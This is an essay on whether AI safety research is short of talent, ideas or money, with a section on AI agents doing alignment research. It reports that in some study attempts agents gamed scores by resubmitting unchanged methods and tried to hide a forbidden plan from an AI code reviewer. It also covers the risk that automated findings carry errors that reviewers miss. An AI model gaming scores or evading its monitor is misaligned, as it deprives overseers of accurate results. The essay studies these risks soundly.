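Staff counts also give a fellow in a first job the same weight as someone who can lead a research group. If most of the 700 people added between 2022 and 2025 were beginners, the supply of experienced people grew much less than the total. Yearly records of what organisations paid for the same job would help, as they did for Goolsbee. If pay rose rapidly for supervisors but changed little for beginners, that would show that supervisors were in short supply as funding grew.

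### If ideas are the real shortage

It may also be that the field has enough money and able people, but nobody knows which research would make advanced AI safe. Carrick Flynn argued a version of this about AI policy in 2017, and Todd reported in 2015 that some funders had similar doubts about technical research.

Output per researcher has fallen for decades across research in general, and many economists take this as a sign that new ideas are getting harder to find. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that much of the fall occurs because expanding research draws in people with less aptitude for it, which lowers the average even if the problems are no harder. They used data on earnings in different sectors, and a model in which people choose the work that best suits their abilities, to estimate that the average ability of researchers had fallen substantially. Allowing for this more than doubled their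 forecast of long-run growth in income per person.

The same reasoning suggests a way to tell a shortage of talent from a shortage of ideas. Suppose 100 researchers produce 100 useful results a year, and the field then doubles to 200 researchers and produces 150.

| | Original 100 people | 100 newcomers | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers are less able | 100 | 50 | 0.75 |
| Good ideas are running out | 75 | 75 | 0.75 |

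Total and average output are the same in both cases, but the output of the researchers who were already in the field differs. If they do as well as before, finding more people like them would help. But if their results have become rarer too, equally able recruits would divide the same few promising questions among more people. Any comparison would have to allow for the time experienced researchers spend supervising newcomers, which leaves them less time for their own work.

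Pay would also differ depending on whether talent or ideas are scarce. If talent is scarce, employers should compete for the best researchers and give them more staff and computing, because these resources help them get more done. If ideas are scarce, doubling the best research group's budget should change little, but a good new idea should make many existing researchers more productive almost at once.

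Some evidence counts against a severe shortage of ideas. Mendel's team tripled its grants without noticing a fall in quality, and Zvi Mowshowitz found more good applications in 2024 than in 2021. But both judged proposals before the research was finished. If nobody knows which research would work, grantmakers can learn little from a plausible proposal about whether the work will succeed.

Tracking applicants' later results would give better evidence. The Long-Term Future Fund scored its applications, so someone could compare applicants just above and just below its threshold several years later, as Jacob and Lefgren did for the NIH. This would show whether small grants change what people produce. To assess the quality of ideas, funders could ask specialists with opposing views to judge finished research without knowing who did it, and check whether the same researchers' work had become more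 or less useful over time.

Jacob Tsimerman's institute may provide another test. Its mathematicians will have money and proven ability, but many will be new to AI safety. If they find useful approaches that existing researchers had missed, the field was short of that kind of talent. A failure would be harder to interpret, because ideas may be scarce or the mathematicians may have needed longer to learn the field.

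The two views overlap when only a very unusual person could have the missing idea, but they still imply different spending. A funder who thinks nobody can recognise the right approach should pay for many different ones. If each has an independent 2 per cent chance of working, 50 approaches give a 64 per cent chance that at least one works. Fifty teams trying the same approach would have little more than a 2 per cent chance between them, however talented they were.

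### Buying research from AI agents

If AI agents can do safety research, a funder can pay for more of it without waiting for new researchers to train or for managers to absorb them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known faults in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. Much of the work took place at Anthropic, which sells the models that served as researchers.

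For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 shared a survey of the literature and worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small open-weight model for about half an hour on a single processor, and shared the result. The agents tried to improve results on several public benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. For all ten faults, the agents' highest-scoring method also improved the result on the hidden benchmark. Methods chosen for further tests still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

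They also paid 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each developing a method. These people proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one every time, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers cost $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The agents' figure excludes the processors and the time of the people who built the system.

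The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers submitted one idea and could not test or revise it, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest, and they accept that researchers at leading companies might have done better.

They then gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. A lack of human ideas was apparently not limiting these runs, but the agents were working on faults that other people had already studied. In the sycophancy runs, 98 per cent of their methods used one basic approach from the published literature. When a second AI accepted only methods it considered novel, the winning method did much better in open-ended tests of power seeking and worse in tests of sycophancy. These results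 are weak evidence about a field that may have no workable approach to its hardest problems.

Another experiment was closer to what a company might do. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated test of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve scores on that kind of test, so the result provides little evidence about faults the test does not cover.

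People still had to decide what to measure. When the agents aimed to improve only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to others, so a good test needs several independent measures. New or rare faults may have no such measures. Other faults may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, so an agent cannot try hundreds of methods on them in a weekend. As agents become cheaper, a field needs more people who can identify a fault and build a trustworthy test for it, and these people may be as scarce as supervisors.

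Someone also has to check the work. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in some it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed its code. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts. An agent that tried harder to avoid detection might have been more successful at it.

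*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that honest agents could cause a similar problem. Much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check, so agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither they nor people notice. If agents produced 1,000 findings, 50 of them badly wrong, and human reviewers had time to check 200 at random, even perfect reviewers would catch only about 10 errors. Reviewers who shared the agents' mistaken assumptions would catch fewer, and a developer might release a dangerous system believing it was safe.
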